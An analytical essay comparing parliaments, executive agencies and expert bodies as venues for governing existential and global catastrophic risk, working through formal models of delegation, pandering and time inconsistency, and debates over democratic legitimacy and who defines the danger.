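# Parliaments, Executive Agencies and Expert Bodies as Venues for Governing Existential Risk

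## The three kinds of institution and what each can decide

People who want a government to reduce the risk of human extinction must choose which part of it to persuade. Three kinds of institution hold the relevant powers. The legislature, usually called a parliament or congress, is the elected body that makes laws, approves spending and oversees the executive. The executive is the president or ministers and the departments and agencies they direct. Expert bodies hire people for their technical knowledge, and they advise, test or regulate. Each is a venue, meaning an institution with authority over an issue, where advocates can seek a decision.

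A group with five staff cannot work on every venue at once, as a large lobby can. Winning over a parliamentary committee takes different contacts, documents and timing from briefing a ministry. A law, a presidential order and a test result also have different effects.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. This follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, which *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes as covering outcomes that "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

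The part about lost prospects covers cases without extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists several: a nuclear war or pandemic after which the survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. Greaves adds that the term should not be defined by extinction as such, because humanity will end at some point whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can count as a catastrophe.

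A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity would recover. Some writers set a threshold, such as the death of about a tenth of the world's population or comparable damage, which *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024) takes from a 2016 report.

American law defines "existential risk" more narrowly than philosophers do. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* has used the term to mean only human extinction. Under the statute, a permanent world dictatorship would be at most a global catastrophic risk. An advocate who uses the philosophers' sense with an American official is therefore departing from the legal definition, though the statute orders an assessment of both existential and global catastrophic risks.

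### What a legislature can do

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. Saiegh's *LawMaking* (2014) explains that statutes rank below only a constitution and above administrative regulations. A legislature can use a statute to forbid an experiment, require a licence, create an agency, or give a minister new powers. The legislature also approves government spending. Its committees hold inquiries, where they can question ministers and company heads in public even when no bill is planned. Many legislatures confirm senior appointments, and some can remove officials or bring down a government.

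The American statute on catastrophic risk is a fair example. Congress ordered the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment across federal bodies from the Treasury to NASA. Every ten years, a report goes to four congressional committees with expert estimates of the risk over the next 30 years and, where appropriate, recommendations for legislation. Congress also asked for plans to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe. The statute does not ban or license anything. The Department of Homeland Security has since published the first assessment, which Pielke discusses in *Global Existential Risks*.

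According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Proactive parliaments* (2025), the Chilean Senate's committee on future challenges played a key role in passing the 2018 law that created a science ministry. The committee also made sure the law provided for a council to present long-term national strategies and a body to coordinate science policy between ministries.

Most bills never get this far. A committee can report against a bill or never report on it, and in many countries unfinished bills lapse at the end of the session. Legislating on money is even harder for members. Saiegh notes that in a third of national legislatures, only the executive may introduce bills on taxes, spending and government debt. A member there who wants to fund a pandemic laboratory has to find a minister to propose the budget.

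### What an executive can do

A president or minister can often act without waiting for a vote. In the United States, the best-known instrument is the executive order, an instruction to the executive branch that a later president can revoke alone. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute grants a general power to issue them. Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021) that this power is considered an inherent part of the presidency. An order cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and if it rests on a statute, Congress can change that statute.

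A delegated rule is a binding rule that an agency or minister makes under power granted by a statute. For example, a legislature might require a licence for work on dangerous pathogens and leave an agency to write the conditions. Legislators usually delegate in this way because they lack the time and knowledge to write the conditions themselves. Delegated rules bind people and companies outside government as far as the statute allows, whereas executive orders mainly direct officials.

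Emergency powers let an executive act at once, normally for a limited period, on authority that a constitution or statute sets out in advance. Agencies also make routine decisions that need no new law, such as whom to hire, what to inspect, which research to fund within the budget, and what to raise with other governments. This routine work may be the part of the state most accessible to advocates.

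When a chief executive acts alone by decree, courts look harder at the decree than they would at a statute, and some legislatures can overturn it, according to Saiegh in *Policy differences among parliamentary and presidential systems*. A chief executive who wants a policy to survive a lawsuit therefore has good reason to ask the legislature for a statute.

### Advisers, testers and regulators

Expert bodies differ so much in their powers that an argument about one often fails for another.

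An advisory body writes reports but cannot compel anyone to act. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, which Jones and colleagues describe, has worked inside the Prime Minister's Office since 2009. It trains civil servants in scenario planning and studies low-probability, high-impact events, but it cannot intervene in legislation or penalise anyone. A testing body examines an item such as a reactor design, a virus sample or an AI model, and reports what it found. It needs access to the item, through either a law or the owner's consent. A regulatory body can grant or refuse permission, make rules and punish breaches.

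Jones and colleagues tabulate six institutions for future generations, none of which does any testing. Those in Finland, Scotland and Singapore only research, advise and educate. The Welsh commissioner's recommendations are binding, and Israel's commission could delay bills. Hungary's commissioner, an environmental lawyer elected by parliament, took on more than 200 substantive cases a year and could call, with police backing, for a halt to environmental damage.

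The complaint that unelected specialists are making political choices is a serious objection to a regulator who can close a laboratory. It has almost no force against the Singaporean centre, because ministers can ignore its reports. The usual complaint about advisers is that they can be ignored, which nobody would say of a regulator. The worry about testers is mostly about access, since an institute that examines only what companies choose to hand over may be competent and honest and still miss what matters.

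Two further distinctions apply to all of these. A body has statutory footing when a statute, and not merely a minister's decision, establishes it or sets its duties or powers. An agency is independent when the law protects its leaders from dismissal at will. In the United States that protection is now in doubt. The law governing the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition agency, let a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but President Trump removed the commissioner Rebecca Slaughter anyway. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court sided with the president by six votes to three and overturned a 1935 precedent (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The Federal Reserve kept its protection in a separate case the same day. Dozens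 of other commissions have similar clauses in their statutes, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* describes those clauses as legally precarious.

### Parliamentary and presidential systems

How much control the legislature and the executive have over each other depends on the constitution. In a presidential system, voters elect the chief executive, directly or through an electoral college. The president and legislature both serve fixed terms, and neither can cut the other's short for political reasons. In a parliamentary system, the legislature chooses the head of government and can remove that person, while the government can usually ask for an early election. Most ministers in a parliamentary system also sit in the legislature, which presidential systems usually forbid.

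The effect on lawmaking is large. The table uses the averages in Saiegh's *LawMaking*. The numbers of bills passed are rough because they come from multiplying the share introduced by the success rate.

| Of every 100 bills introduced | Parliamentary system | Presidential system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government bills | about 70 | about 25 |
| Government bills that become law | about 56 | about 16 |
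| Individual members' bills | about 27 | about 72 |
| Individual members' bills that become law | about 5 at most | about 14 |

Individual members propose nearly half the laws that pass in the average presidential system, and fewer than one in ten in the average parliamentary one. These figures count all laws equally, regardless of their importance. In a parliamentary country, an advocate who wants a statute mostly needs the support of a minister or of a party about to enter government. Backbenchers are weak sponsors, though some later become ministers. In a presidential country, a legislator can initiate a law from outside the executive, but the president can usually veto it, and most constitutions then require a supermajority, typically two-thirds, to override the veto.

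Presidential systems deadlock less than observers often say. Saiegh compared the percentage of the executive's bills that legislatures approved in 52 countries between 1946 and 2012. Prime ministers got about 83 per cent through, with or without a majority. Presidents got 67.5 per cent through with a majority and 62.6 per cent without one. These rates somewhat overstate the success of both, because chief executives can avoid sending bills that they expect to lose. A costly precaution against an unlikely disaster could easily be among the bills left out of the figures for this reason.

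A government with a parliamentary majority can also fail to get its way. In March 2003 the Turkish government, whose party held a large majority, asked parliament to let 62,000 American troops into the country. Members voted 264 to 251 in favour, but 19 abstained, and the motion fell short of the required majority of those present. The number of actors who can block a change, whom political scientists call veto players, matters more than whether a system is parliamentary or presidential. A coalition of several parties can contain more veto players than a presidential system in which one party controls both branches.

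### Moving an issue to another venue

Political scientists have studied what happens when an issue moves from one institution to another. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the outline for their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, sets out to explain why American policies stay the same for decades and then change suddenly. They used press coverage, congressional records and regulatory data to follow eight issues through the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and car safety.

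Nuclear power is their fullest case. In 1955 Americans expected reactors to make electricity "too cheap to meter". Two decades and billions of dollars later, they thought the technology was dangerous and its promoters devious, and an alliance of industry and officials that had seemed unassailable had broken up.

*Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) explains that a small circle of officials and interest groups holds a policy monopoly for as long as everyone accepts its policy image, meaning its account of what the issue is about. Often the image is that the problem is solved, or is too technical for outsiders. Those the circle excludes have a reason to go "venue shopping", which means taking the issue to a legislative committee, a court or another level of government that has authority over it and whose members do not share the image. New attention changes the image, which draws in more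 venues, and the monopoly may collapse. Baumgartner and Jones found in their 1993 book that dramatic policy changes generally came with a rise in government attention, or when a previously uninvolved venue took up the issue.

Eight American issues, several of them famous defeats for an industry, show that a change of venue can break a monopoly, but not how often the attempt fails. Cairney points out that most policy stays with small specialist circles because politicians who attend to one issue must ignore ninety-nine others. The process can also favor an industry. Baumgartner and Jones describe waves of enthusiasm as well as criticism, and enthusiasm gave the nuclear industry its friendly institutions. Advocates who move a little-noticed technical question from an agency to a congress should expect their opponents to follow them there.

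### Where governments keep their foresight units

*Expanding anticipatory governance to legislatures* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2022) reports that most state foresight bodies, the units that study long-range trends and dangers, operate under the executive. Legislative ones have spread slowly and exist in only a few countries. Executive examples in the OECD's *Stand-alone advisory capability between policy areas providing methodological support* include the Futures Team in Britain's defence ministry and a Portuguese network of planning bodies from each area of government.

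*Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*, a 2023 follow-up, reports an email survey of all 192 national legislatures. Only 16 per cent replied, so the researchers also checked every parliament's website. They found ten existing bodies (eight committees and two research centres) and three short-lived ones that no longer existed. The website check makes the list more reliable than the response rate suggests, but the survey covered only legislatures and provides no matching count of executive units. Aceituno (2025), in *Parliamentary Committees for the Future*, uses looser criteria and counts at least 14 bodies. Its table of active bodies includes a Scottish forum and an informal British group; without those two, the only addition to the ten is Paraguay's commission of 2022.

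Legislators themselves account for much of the slowness. Only they can set up a parliamentary committee, and existing committees resist losing responsibilities to new ones. The German Bundestag twice rejected a committee for the future because existing committees feared a "supercommittee". In South Korea, two successive speakers of parliament wanted a committee, but members and the finance ministry resisted, and the speakers got a research institute instead. Finland's pioneering Committee for the Future exists because one member of parliament, Eero Paloheimo, collected 167 signatures in the 200-seat parliament despite objections from its senior officials.

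Even the Finnish committee does not normally process bills. It responds to the government's periodic report on the future and runs its own studies, so it works like an advisory body although it sits in a legislature. In *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking*, Koskimaa and Raunio (2024) liken this role to a scientific seminar. Foresight also covers much more than existential risk. Only one of the institutions that Jones and colleagues examined had explicitly considered global catastrophic or existential risks.

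### Five tests for comparing venues

An advocate can compare the venues on five properties. Legitimacy is the degree to which the people affected by a decision chose the decision-makers and can dismiss them. Speed is how quickly a proposal becomes a working measure. Competence is the venue's access to people who understand a hazard well enough to judge the evidence about it. Durability is the chance that a measure outlasts the government that adopted it. Resistance to misuse is how hard it would be for an industry, a faction or a ruler to use the venue's powers for their own ends.

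## Formal models of when elected politicians should delegate

When an elected official knows more than the voters, the decision that would serve them best may lose her the next election. Economists and political scientists have built small mathematical models of this problem, mostly with central banks, courts and taxes in mind. None of the main models concerns existential risk, so anyone applying their conclusions to it has to examine their assumptions carefully.

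### Elections and pandering

Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, compared three ways of making a public decision. Voters can decide by referendum, or leave the decision to a "politician", who faces re-election, or to a "judge", who does not. A regulator with secure tenure counts as a judge.

The model has two periods. In each, someone chooses between two actions, only one of which is right for the public. Voters do not know which, but they have an opinion, and the popular action is right with probability p. On technical questions p is close to a half, and on familiar questions of basic values it is higher. Officials know which action is right, but they may not want it. An official shares the public's interest with probability q, which is also at least a half, and otherwise prefers the wrong action. Voters cannot see which kind of official they have. (Maskin and Tirole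 write π for q.)

Each official wants to leave a legacy by being the person who takes the action she prefers. She also wants to stay in office. If G is the value of the legacy, R the value of office and β the weight she gives to the future, the comparison comes down to one number:

δ = β(G + R) / G

When δ is above 1, keeping her job matters more to her than getting this decision her way.

Suppose officials followed their own preferences, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.7. Officials who share the public's interest would choose the popular action more often than the others. By Bayes' rule, an official who chose it would be on the public's side with probability 0.78, and one who chose the unpopular action with probability 0.61. A challenger would be on the public's side with probability 0.70. Sensible voters would therefore dismiss the official who chose the unpopular action, even though she was probably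 on their side and knew something they did not.

An official with δ above 1 anticipates this and takes the popular action regardless of what she knows. This is pandering, which means choosing what voters currently believe is right over what the official knows to be right. Her choice is then right with probability p, the same as in a referendum. An unelected official follows her own preference and is right with probability q. If p = 0.6 and q = 0.7, the unelected official is ten percentage points more likely to be right. If the public is better informed, so that p = 0.8, the elected official has the advantage by the same margin.

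No election follows the second period, so the politician then follows her own preference too. The table gives the expected number of right decisions out of two.

| With q = 0.7 | Formula | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Referendum | 2p | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Unelected official | 2q | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Elected official, strong wish for office (δ > 1) | p + q | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| Elected official, weak wish for office (δ < 1) | q[1 + q + 2p(1 − q)] | 1.44 | 1.53 |

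A politician who badly wants re-election is never the best of the three options, because p + q always lies between 2p and 2q. If voters know enough to make her better than the judge, deciding for themselves would be better still. A politician who cares more about the decision than the job is always better than the judge. Her first-period decision is no better than the judge's, but voters learn from it and can replace her.

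These results assume that voters learn nothing about the decision before they vote. Let f be the probability that they find out in time whether it was right. Full pandering can then continue only if δ(1 − 2f) is at least 1. For an official with δ = 2, f must be a quarter or less. Once f passes a half, the same official does the right thing even if she dislikes it, because voters would probably find out if she didn't. The expected score rises to 1 + q, or 1.7, which is higher than every figure in the table.

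For most existential risks, public information is poor, so p is near a half, and feedback is slow, so f is near zero. Voters have no experience of an engineered pandemic, for example, and a decision about which experiments to permit may not prove right or wrong for decades. With δ above 1, the unelected official therefore does better.

Maskin and Tirole add another argument for the judge by assuming that officials must spend effort c to learn which action is right. A judge will make the effort if (1 − p)G is greater than c. A politician needs a stronger reason, because she can already learn from an opinion poll what will keep her in office, and acting on what she learns about the right action may get her dismissed. They conclude that appointed officials may be best suited to making technical decisions.

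They also conclude that elected officials should make the most important decisions. A decision such as whether to go to war carries a larger legacy, which lowers δ. If β = 1 and G = R = 1, δ is 2 on an ordinary issue. On an issue with three times the usual legacy, δ falls to two-thirds and the official stops pandering. This conclusion may not extend to existential risk, because it is doubtful that preventing a catastrophe carries that kind of legacy. People do not see a disaster that was prevented, and an official who hopes to be remembered has more visible things to do.

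An extension of the model divides voters into a majority and a minority. Unelected officials do best when the majority's choice is very likely to seriously harm the minority, and elected officials do best when such harm is moderately likely. People not yet born resemble an outvoted minority, though unelected officials may care no more about them than voters do.

The evidence Maskin and Tirole cite is about smaller matters. People file employment-discrimination charges at a higher rate in American states where judges face re-election, and household electricity is cheaper in states that elect their utility regulators. Elections clearly change what officials do, but neither finding shows that elected officials make worse decisions. Lower electricity prices, for example, could result from either pandering or good regulation.

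### Ability, effort and career officials

Maskin and Tirole's judge does good work because she cares about the result. Alesina and Tabellini (2007), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, drop that assumption, so all their officials need an outside reason to make an effort. A politician wants to satisfy voters enough to be re-elected, while a career official, such as a central bank governor, wants professional peers and future employers to think her able.

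The result of a policy depends on ability, effort and luck:

y = θ + a + ε

Here θ is the official's ability, a is her effort and ε is noise. Observers see only y. The official chooses her effort before she knows how able she will prove at the task. If σθ² is the variance of ability, σε² the variance of the noise and C′(a) the cost of a little more effort, then each kind of official works up to the point where:

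Career official: C′(a) = σθ² / (σθ² + σε²)

Politician: C′(a) = 1 / √(2π(σθ² + σε²))

The career official works harder when ability varies a lot, because her peers can then infer more about her talent from a good result. The politician works less hard, because she only has to clear the voters' threshold, and her effort changes her chances of clearing it less when the outcome depends more on talent she may or may not have.

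For example, suppose the noise has variance 1 and the cost of effort is a²/2, so that C′(a) = a. Moving from an easy task, where ability has variance 0.25, to a hard one, where it has variance 4, raises the career official's effort from 0.20 to 0.80 and lowers the politician's from 0.36 to 0.18.

Alesina and Tabellini therefore give career officials tasks that need uncommon ability and politicians tasks that mostly need effort. They find that real governments tend to follow this pattern, leaving monetary policy, public debt management and the regulation of utilities to specialists. In Britain, politicians choose the inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. Judging whether a reactor design or a virus experiment is safe looks like the same kind of task.

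The two models disagree about slow feedback. In this one, more noise weakens everybody's incentives. If the variance of ability is 1 and the variance of the noise rises from 1 to 9, the career official's effort drops from 0.50 to 0.10 and the politician's from 0.28 to 0.13, which puts the politician slightly ahead. Experts whom nobody can evaluate have no career reason to try, so the argument that slow feedback favours experts holds only if they care about the outcome for its own sake. Many specialists in dangerous technologies surely do, but an appointments process cannot guarantee it. Alesina and Tabellini add, in the experts' favour, that professional peers can often judge technical work that voters cannot.

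They also consider decisions about who gets what. A politician facing three voters needs only two of them to win, so she splits the benefits between those two, gives the third nothing and can win with less effort. Voters who did not yet know which group they would be in would prefer an official instructed to divide the benefits fairly, if they could trust her to do it. India's non-political Finance Commission shares revenue among the states by set criteria, and one study found its transfers closer to equity goals than those of a parallel commission of politicians. Politicians nevertheless keep such decisions for themselves, because handing out benefits helps them win elections.

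In a model with several tasks, Alesina and Tabellini find that politicians do better when flexibility is valuable or when people who lose from a policy need to be compensated. Career officials do better when a small interest group has a lot at stake. A ban on a dangerous line of research can involve all of these conditions. The firms and scientists who lose income will want compensation, and they will also put pressure on whoever enforces the ban. This is some reason to have politicians decide who bears the losses and specialists decide what is dangerous.

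### What legislators choose to hand over

The models above concern who ought to decide, but in practice politicians usually choose what to delegate. The 2004 working paper version of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* shows that their choices generally differ from the efficient ones. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, explain how the American Congress makes these choices. In their model, legislators want re-election above all, and for each law they decide how much detail to write themselves and how much to leave to an agency, much as a firm decides whether to make a part or buy it.

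Writing the details of a law takes legislators time and knowledge, and it exposes the bill to vote-trading in committee. Leaving the details to an agency means losing some control, since the agency knows more than the legislators do and may answer to a president with other aims. Legislators delegate up to the point where these drawbacks balance, so they should delegate more when an issue is complex and less when the executive's aims differ from theirs.

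Epstein and O'Halloran use airline safety as an example of an issue that legislators gladly delegate. It is technical, Congress and the president want much the same thing, and voters look for someone to blame after a crash but don't reward legislators for a year without one. Tax is the opposite case, because a tax break earns a legislator an industry's gratitude, which the legislator would not want to share with an agency.

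They tested the theory on 257 major American laws passed since the Second World War. For each law they took r, the share of main provisions that gave discretion to the executive. They then counted how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law contained, such as time limits, spending limits, public hearings and reporting duties. If k is that count, the discretion score is:

d = r − r(k / 14)

A law with discretion in 40 per cent of its provisions and seven kinds of constraint scores 0.20. The average was 0.18 and only nine laws scored above 0.5, so Congress rarely delegates power without conditions. Under divided government, when the president's party did not control both chambers, the score was modestly lower, by about 0.04, or roughly a fifth of the average. Laws on more complex subjects gave more discretion. Epstein and O'Halloran measured complexity roughly, mainly by how many hearings a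 committee held, but using the breadth of the committee's responsibilities instead gave the same result.

Their book of the same year, *Delegating Powers*, tests further versions of the conflict prediction. One is that Congress will give power to agencies further from the president's control when the president is from the other party. If so, legislators may set up an independent agency out of distrust of the president as well as respect for expertise.

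The laws with the highest scores mostly dealt with defence, health and the environment. The act that created NASA scored 0.51 and the Clean Air Act amendments of 1966 scored 0.57. Epstein and O'Halloran think Congress delegates freely in these areas because bad policy can have drastic results and good policy wins few votes. Existential risk fits that description, so legislators should be willing to delegate it once they take it up. However, legislators can tell when air safety is slipping and hold the agency to account, which they can't do as readily for existential risk.

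Politicians may delegate to avoid blame. Fox and Jordan, in *Delegation and accountability*, model legislators who can set policy themselves or leave it to an expert official, and identify conditions under which delegating gives the legislator plausible deniability. A legislator who expects to be blamed for a catastrophe might create an agency mainly so that someone else is responsible. The agency's advocates could not then count on its sponsors to fund it or pay attention to it.

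### Promises that a government has reason to break

A government can fail even when its officials have good intentions, full information and a reason to try, because it may later have an incentive to abandon a policy that was best when it was announced. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made this problem, called time inconsistency, famous in 1977.

The standard example is inflation, which Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet (2024) model in *On the Optimal Allocation of Policy-Making* in a form that is easy to illustrate with numbers. Suppose unemployment is naturally 5 per cent and everyone would like inflation of 2 per cent. Central bankers announce 2 per cent, and firms set wages to match. Each point of inflation above what firms expected cuts unemployment by a point. The bankers want to minimise the square of unemployment plus the square of the gap between inflation and 2 per cent.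 Once wages are fixed, their best choice is inflation of 4.5 per cent, which brings unemployment down to 2.5 per cent.

Firms can work this out, so they never believe the announcement. They set wages for higher inflation, and their expectations settle only at 7 per cent, the rate at which the bankers no longer gain from a surprise. Unemployment is then back at 5 per cent, so the country has five extra points of inflation and nothing to show for it, even though nobody was incompetent or corrupt.

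Safety rules can have the same structure. A government might promise to close any laboratory that breaks its containment rules. Laboratories decide how much to spend on containment before any breach occurs. After a breach, closing the laboratory would destroy jobs and useful research without undoing the breach, so ministers who are free to reconsider will often just issue a warning. Laboratories that expect only a warning spend less on containment than they would if ministers could not withdraw the threat.

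One remedy is to give the decision to someone whose preferences differ from the public's. Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 for an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than most people do. The equivalent for laboratories would be a regulator who is stricter than the voters. She would be chosen because, in Maskin and Tirole's terms, she does not fully share the public's interest.

Time inconsistency alone is not enough to determine who should decide. Alesina and Tabellini point out that taxing and spending decisions are also time-inconsistent, yet hardly any country delegates them to independent officials.

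### Legislature or agency

Dovis and colleagues use the problem to examine which branch should make a decision. Their answer goes against the usual view that legislatures are slow and principled while agencies are quick and flexible.

In their model, two parties want different policies, and events change which policy is best. Society sets a list of permitted policies in advance. If an executive agency decides, the party in power appoints its head, who must choose from the list. If the legislature decides, the party in power can still choose from the list alone, and the only difference is that it can also adopt any other policy the opposition accepts.

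Whether society does better with the legislature or the agency depends on polarisation and bias. Polarisation is the distance between the parties' preferred policies. Bias is the distance between what society should want and what the parties want on average. For any given polarisation, society does at least as well with the legislature when bias is below one threshold, and strictly better with the agency when bias is above a higher one. The theorem does not establish which is better between the two thresholds. If polarisation is extreme, both arrangements end in the same fixed policy.

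Suppose biosafety rules can range from 0 to 100 in strictness, and two equally strong parties want 40 and 60. If the right level is 50, almost any compromise between them is good for the public, and the legislature is the better place to set the rules. Deadlock does little harm, because it stops each party from moving the policy towards its own preference, and both will still agree to act in a real emergency. Now suppose the right level is 90, because neither party gives enough weight to catastrophe. Any deal between them will move a strict rule towards 40 or 60, so the public is better off with an agency whose mandate sets the level at 90 and leaves no room to bargain.

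The proof shows that, with two equal parties, the agency does better if the bias exceeds the sum of half the polarisation and the standard deviation of the shocks. In the example, the bias is 40 and half the polarisation is 10, so the standard deviation must be below 30. A fixed rule cannot follow events, so the case for it weakens as the hazard becomes less predictable, which is a problem with a technology that changes every few months.

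Dovis and colleagues therefore favour agencies with little discretion, and they warn against giving an issue to an agency just because the legislature cannot agree on it. They cite environmental enforcement, where fines and violation notices to polluters fell sharply between the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations. The kind of agency they favour needs nonpartisan courts that will hold it to its mandate. It does not need the protection from dismissal that the Supreme Court struck down in *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the governing party chooses its head anyway.

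Their last results show that legislators' willingness to leave such a mandate alone depends on the source of the bias. If the bias is simply a difference in preferences, both parties want a looser rule than the public needs, so both gain by voting to loosen it. If it comes from severe time inconsistency, the parties themselves suffer when nobody believes their promises, so they have a reason to keep the rule.

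The case for delegation therefore depends heavily on why politicians neglect existential risk. The laboratory example is one of time inconsistency. A more common explanation is that the costs of precaution fall on today's voters, while most of the benefits go to people who cannot vote yet. This is an ordinary bias, and it gives legislators the most reason to undo a strict mandate when the public most needs one.

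### Decisions with no second try

All of these models include someone who survives to judge the result, which human extinction would rule out. Even a decade without catastrophe is poor evidence that a policy was sound. Suppose a careless policy carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in each term of office and a careful one carries 0.1 per cent. A voter who initially thinks the government is equally likely to be careless or careful should, after a term without catastrophe, lower the probability of carelessness only from 50 per cent to 49.8, which is too small a change to discipline any government.

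Near misses, inspections and test results can show how well officials are managing a risk before a catastrophe happens, so they can partly replace information about outcomes. Maskin and Tirole discuss independent evaluation boards, such as the US Congress's audit office, as a way of speeding up feedback on elected officials. They suggest that the evaluators should not be elected, since elected evaluators might pander too. This is an argument for expert testers and auditors, who could make elected officials behave better without taking decisions away from them.

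A one-time decision also weakens the argument for leaving important matters to elected officials. In Maskin and Tirole's model, a politician who cares little about office does no better than a judge in the first period. Her advantage of 1.44 to 1.40 comes entirely from the second period, after voters have had a chance to replace her. When nearly everything depends on the first decision, being able to replace her later adds almost no benefit.

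Leaving repeated decisions to the same unaccountable official also raises the risk of repeated errors. A judge who makes two decisions gets both right if she shares the public's interest and both wrong if she does not. If the probability that she shares it is q = 0.7, the chance of two wrong decisions is 30 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if a new official decides each time. Maskin (2010), in *How Accountable Should Public Officials Be?*, concludes that a public that dislikes risk should limit how much it leaves to unaccountable officials.

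His conclusion depends on people surviving their mistakes. If one wrong decision is fatal, only the chance of getting both decisions right matters, and this is 70 per cent with the long-serving judge and 49 per cent with fresh officials. The judge now also beats a referendum when p = 0.8, since voters would get both decisions right only 64 per cent of the time. But the judge in the model has perfect knowledge. If she misjudges the facts one time in ten, her chance of being right twice falls to about 57 per cent and the referendum does better again. Experts on unprecedented hazards disagree a good deal, so they may be wrong more often than that.

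The models depend on an expert's preferences, which the probability q concerns, as well as her knowledge. Specialists may accept more or less risk than the public would. A virologist who has spent her career on dangerous pathogens may think the knowledge gained is worth a risk that the public would refuse. A regulator may accept less risk, because people will blame her for an accident but will never know about a cure she delayed. Knowing q would not settle how far experts should be free to act on such preferences, because that is partly a moral question about who may impose a risk on everyone.

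The British arrangement for inflation suggests a way round this, though compliance would be harder to check. Legislators would decide how much risk the public should bear, and experts would choose how to stay within that limit. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, so a court or committee can see when a central bank has missed its target. But nobody can measure the yearly probability of human extinction well enough to tell whether a regulator has kept it below one in a million. A statute would therefore have to name things that inspectors can check, such as containment levels or required tests, and legislators would have to revise the list whenever new technology made it outdated.

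## Democratic legitimacy: who may decide about a risk to everyone

If legislators set the level of risk and experts work out how to stay within it, elected people must have some special claim to set the level. The usual defence of that claim is an argument about consent:

1. An existential risk falls on everyone, including people who gain nothing from the activity that creates it.
2. How much risk to accept for how much benefit is a value judgement, which facts alone cannot settle.
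3. Knowing more about a hazard gives nobody special authority over values.
4. Elected representatives, debating and voting in public, should therefore decide.

The first step is close to true by definition. For the second, imagine two virologists who agree that an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic and a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing a vaccine. They can still disagree about whether to go ahead, and no further measurement would settle the disagreement.

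The philosopher David Estlund rejects the third step as the "expert/boss fallacy". *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises his objection: knowing best does not by itself give someone the right to give orders. A surgeon may know exactly what an operation would do for a patient but still needs the patient's permission.

The last step is the weakest, because even if experts have no special authority over values, it does not follow that a legislature does. One could make the same case for a referendum, a citizens' assembly chosen by lot or a directly elected president. Unlike a presidency, a legislature includes the losing side, which can question a proposal in public before voting against it. That is some advantage when the decision endangers people who voted for the losing side.

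A majority vote can give a decision legitimacy, but it is not the kind of consent a patient gives a surgeon, because an outvoted citizen cannot refuse her share of the risk. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, defines legitimacy by its effect: people who think a government legitimate feel obliged to comply with policies that hurt them, even when they could easily get away with disobeying. The more a policy hurts people's important interests, the more justification it needs. Setting up a foresight unit needs very little justification, while closing laboratories or permitting an experiment that could kill millions needs a great deal.

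### Who defines the danger

Someone has to decide what counts as an existential risk before anyone can vote on one. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a small and unusual group has made that decision. They call the group's outlook techno-utopian and attribute to it the beliefs that humans should explore becoming something more than human, that the best future contains the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the very distant future often matter most.

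Cremer and Kemp's main evidence is Bostrom's fuller definition, under which humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest physically feasible control over nature. This definition covers both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major new technology. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put the two in the same category.

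They also cite figures on how rare the underlying beliefs are. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes the belief about total well-being. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90 per cent were men and that the median age was in the early thirties. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and it receives a lot of money from very rich donors.

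These figures show that the researchers are unrepresentative. They are weaker evidence that the public would reject the researchers' priorities. Cremer and Kemp accept that nobody has surveyed the wider population on transhumanist premises, and that most people would agree on avoiding extinction. Their criticism therefore applies mainly to the part of the definition about lost prospects, which the American statute leaves out. An advocate who asks Congress to prevent human extinction appeals to a value that nearly everyone shares, but asking it to protect humanity's long-term potential means asking legislators to take a side on which futures are worth having.

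The choice of definition can also affect policy. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord ranks AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next century, but Cremer and Kemp read the book as recommending research into safe advanced AI rather than delaying or stopping the technology. Someone who did not see slower progress as a loss might well choose to delay it.

Cremer and Kemp propose putting such recommendations before deliberative assemblies and waiting for ordinary citizens to approve them. Their case is stronger for citizens' assemblies than for parliaments. They borrow the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that random selection would be unlikely to produce, and every elected parliament fits that definition. However, it would usually take a legislature to turn an assembly's conclusions into law.

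### People without a vote

A more direct objection to the consent argument is that a legislature represents few of the people at risk. The American Congress answers to about 4 per cent of the people alive today and to nobody born later. Scharpf points out that majority rule is legitimate only within a political community of the right kind, and not every group of people is one. Kenyans have no reason to accept being outvoted by Americans on whether a dangerous technology goes ahead.

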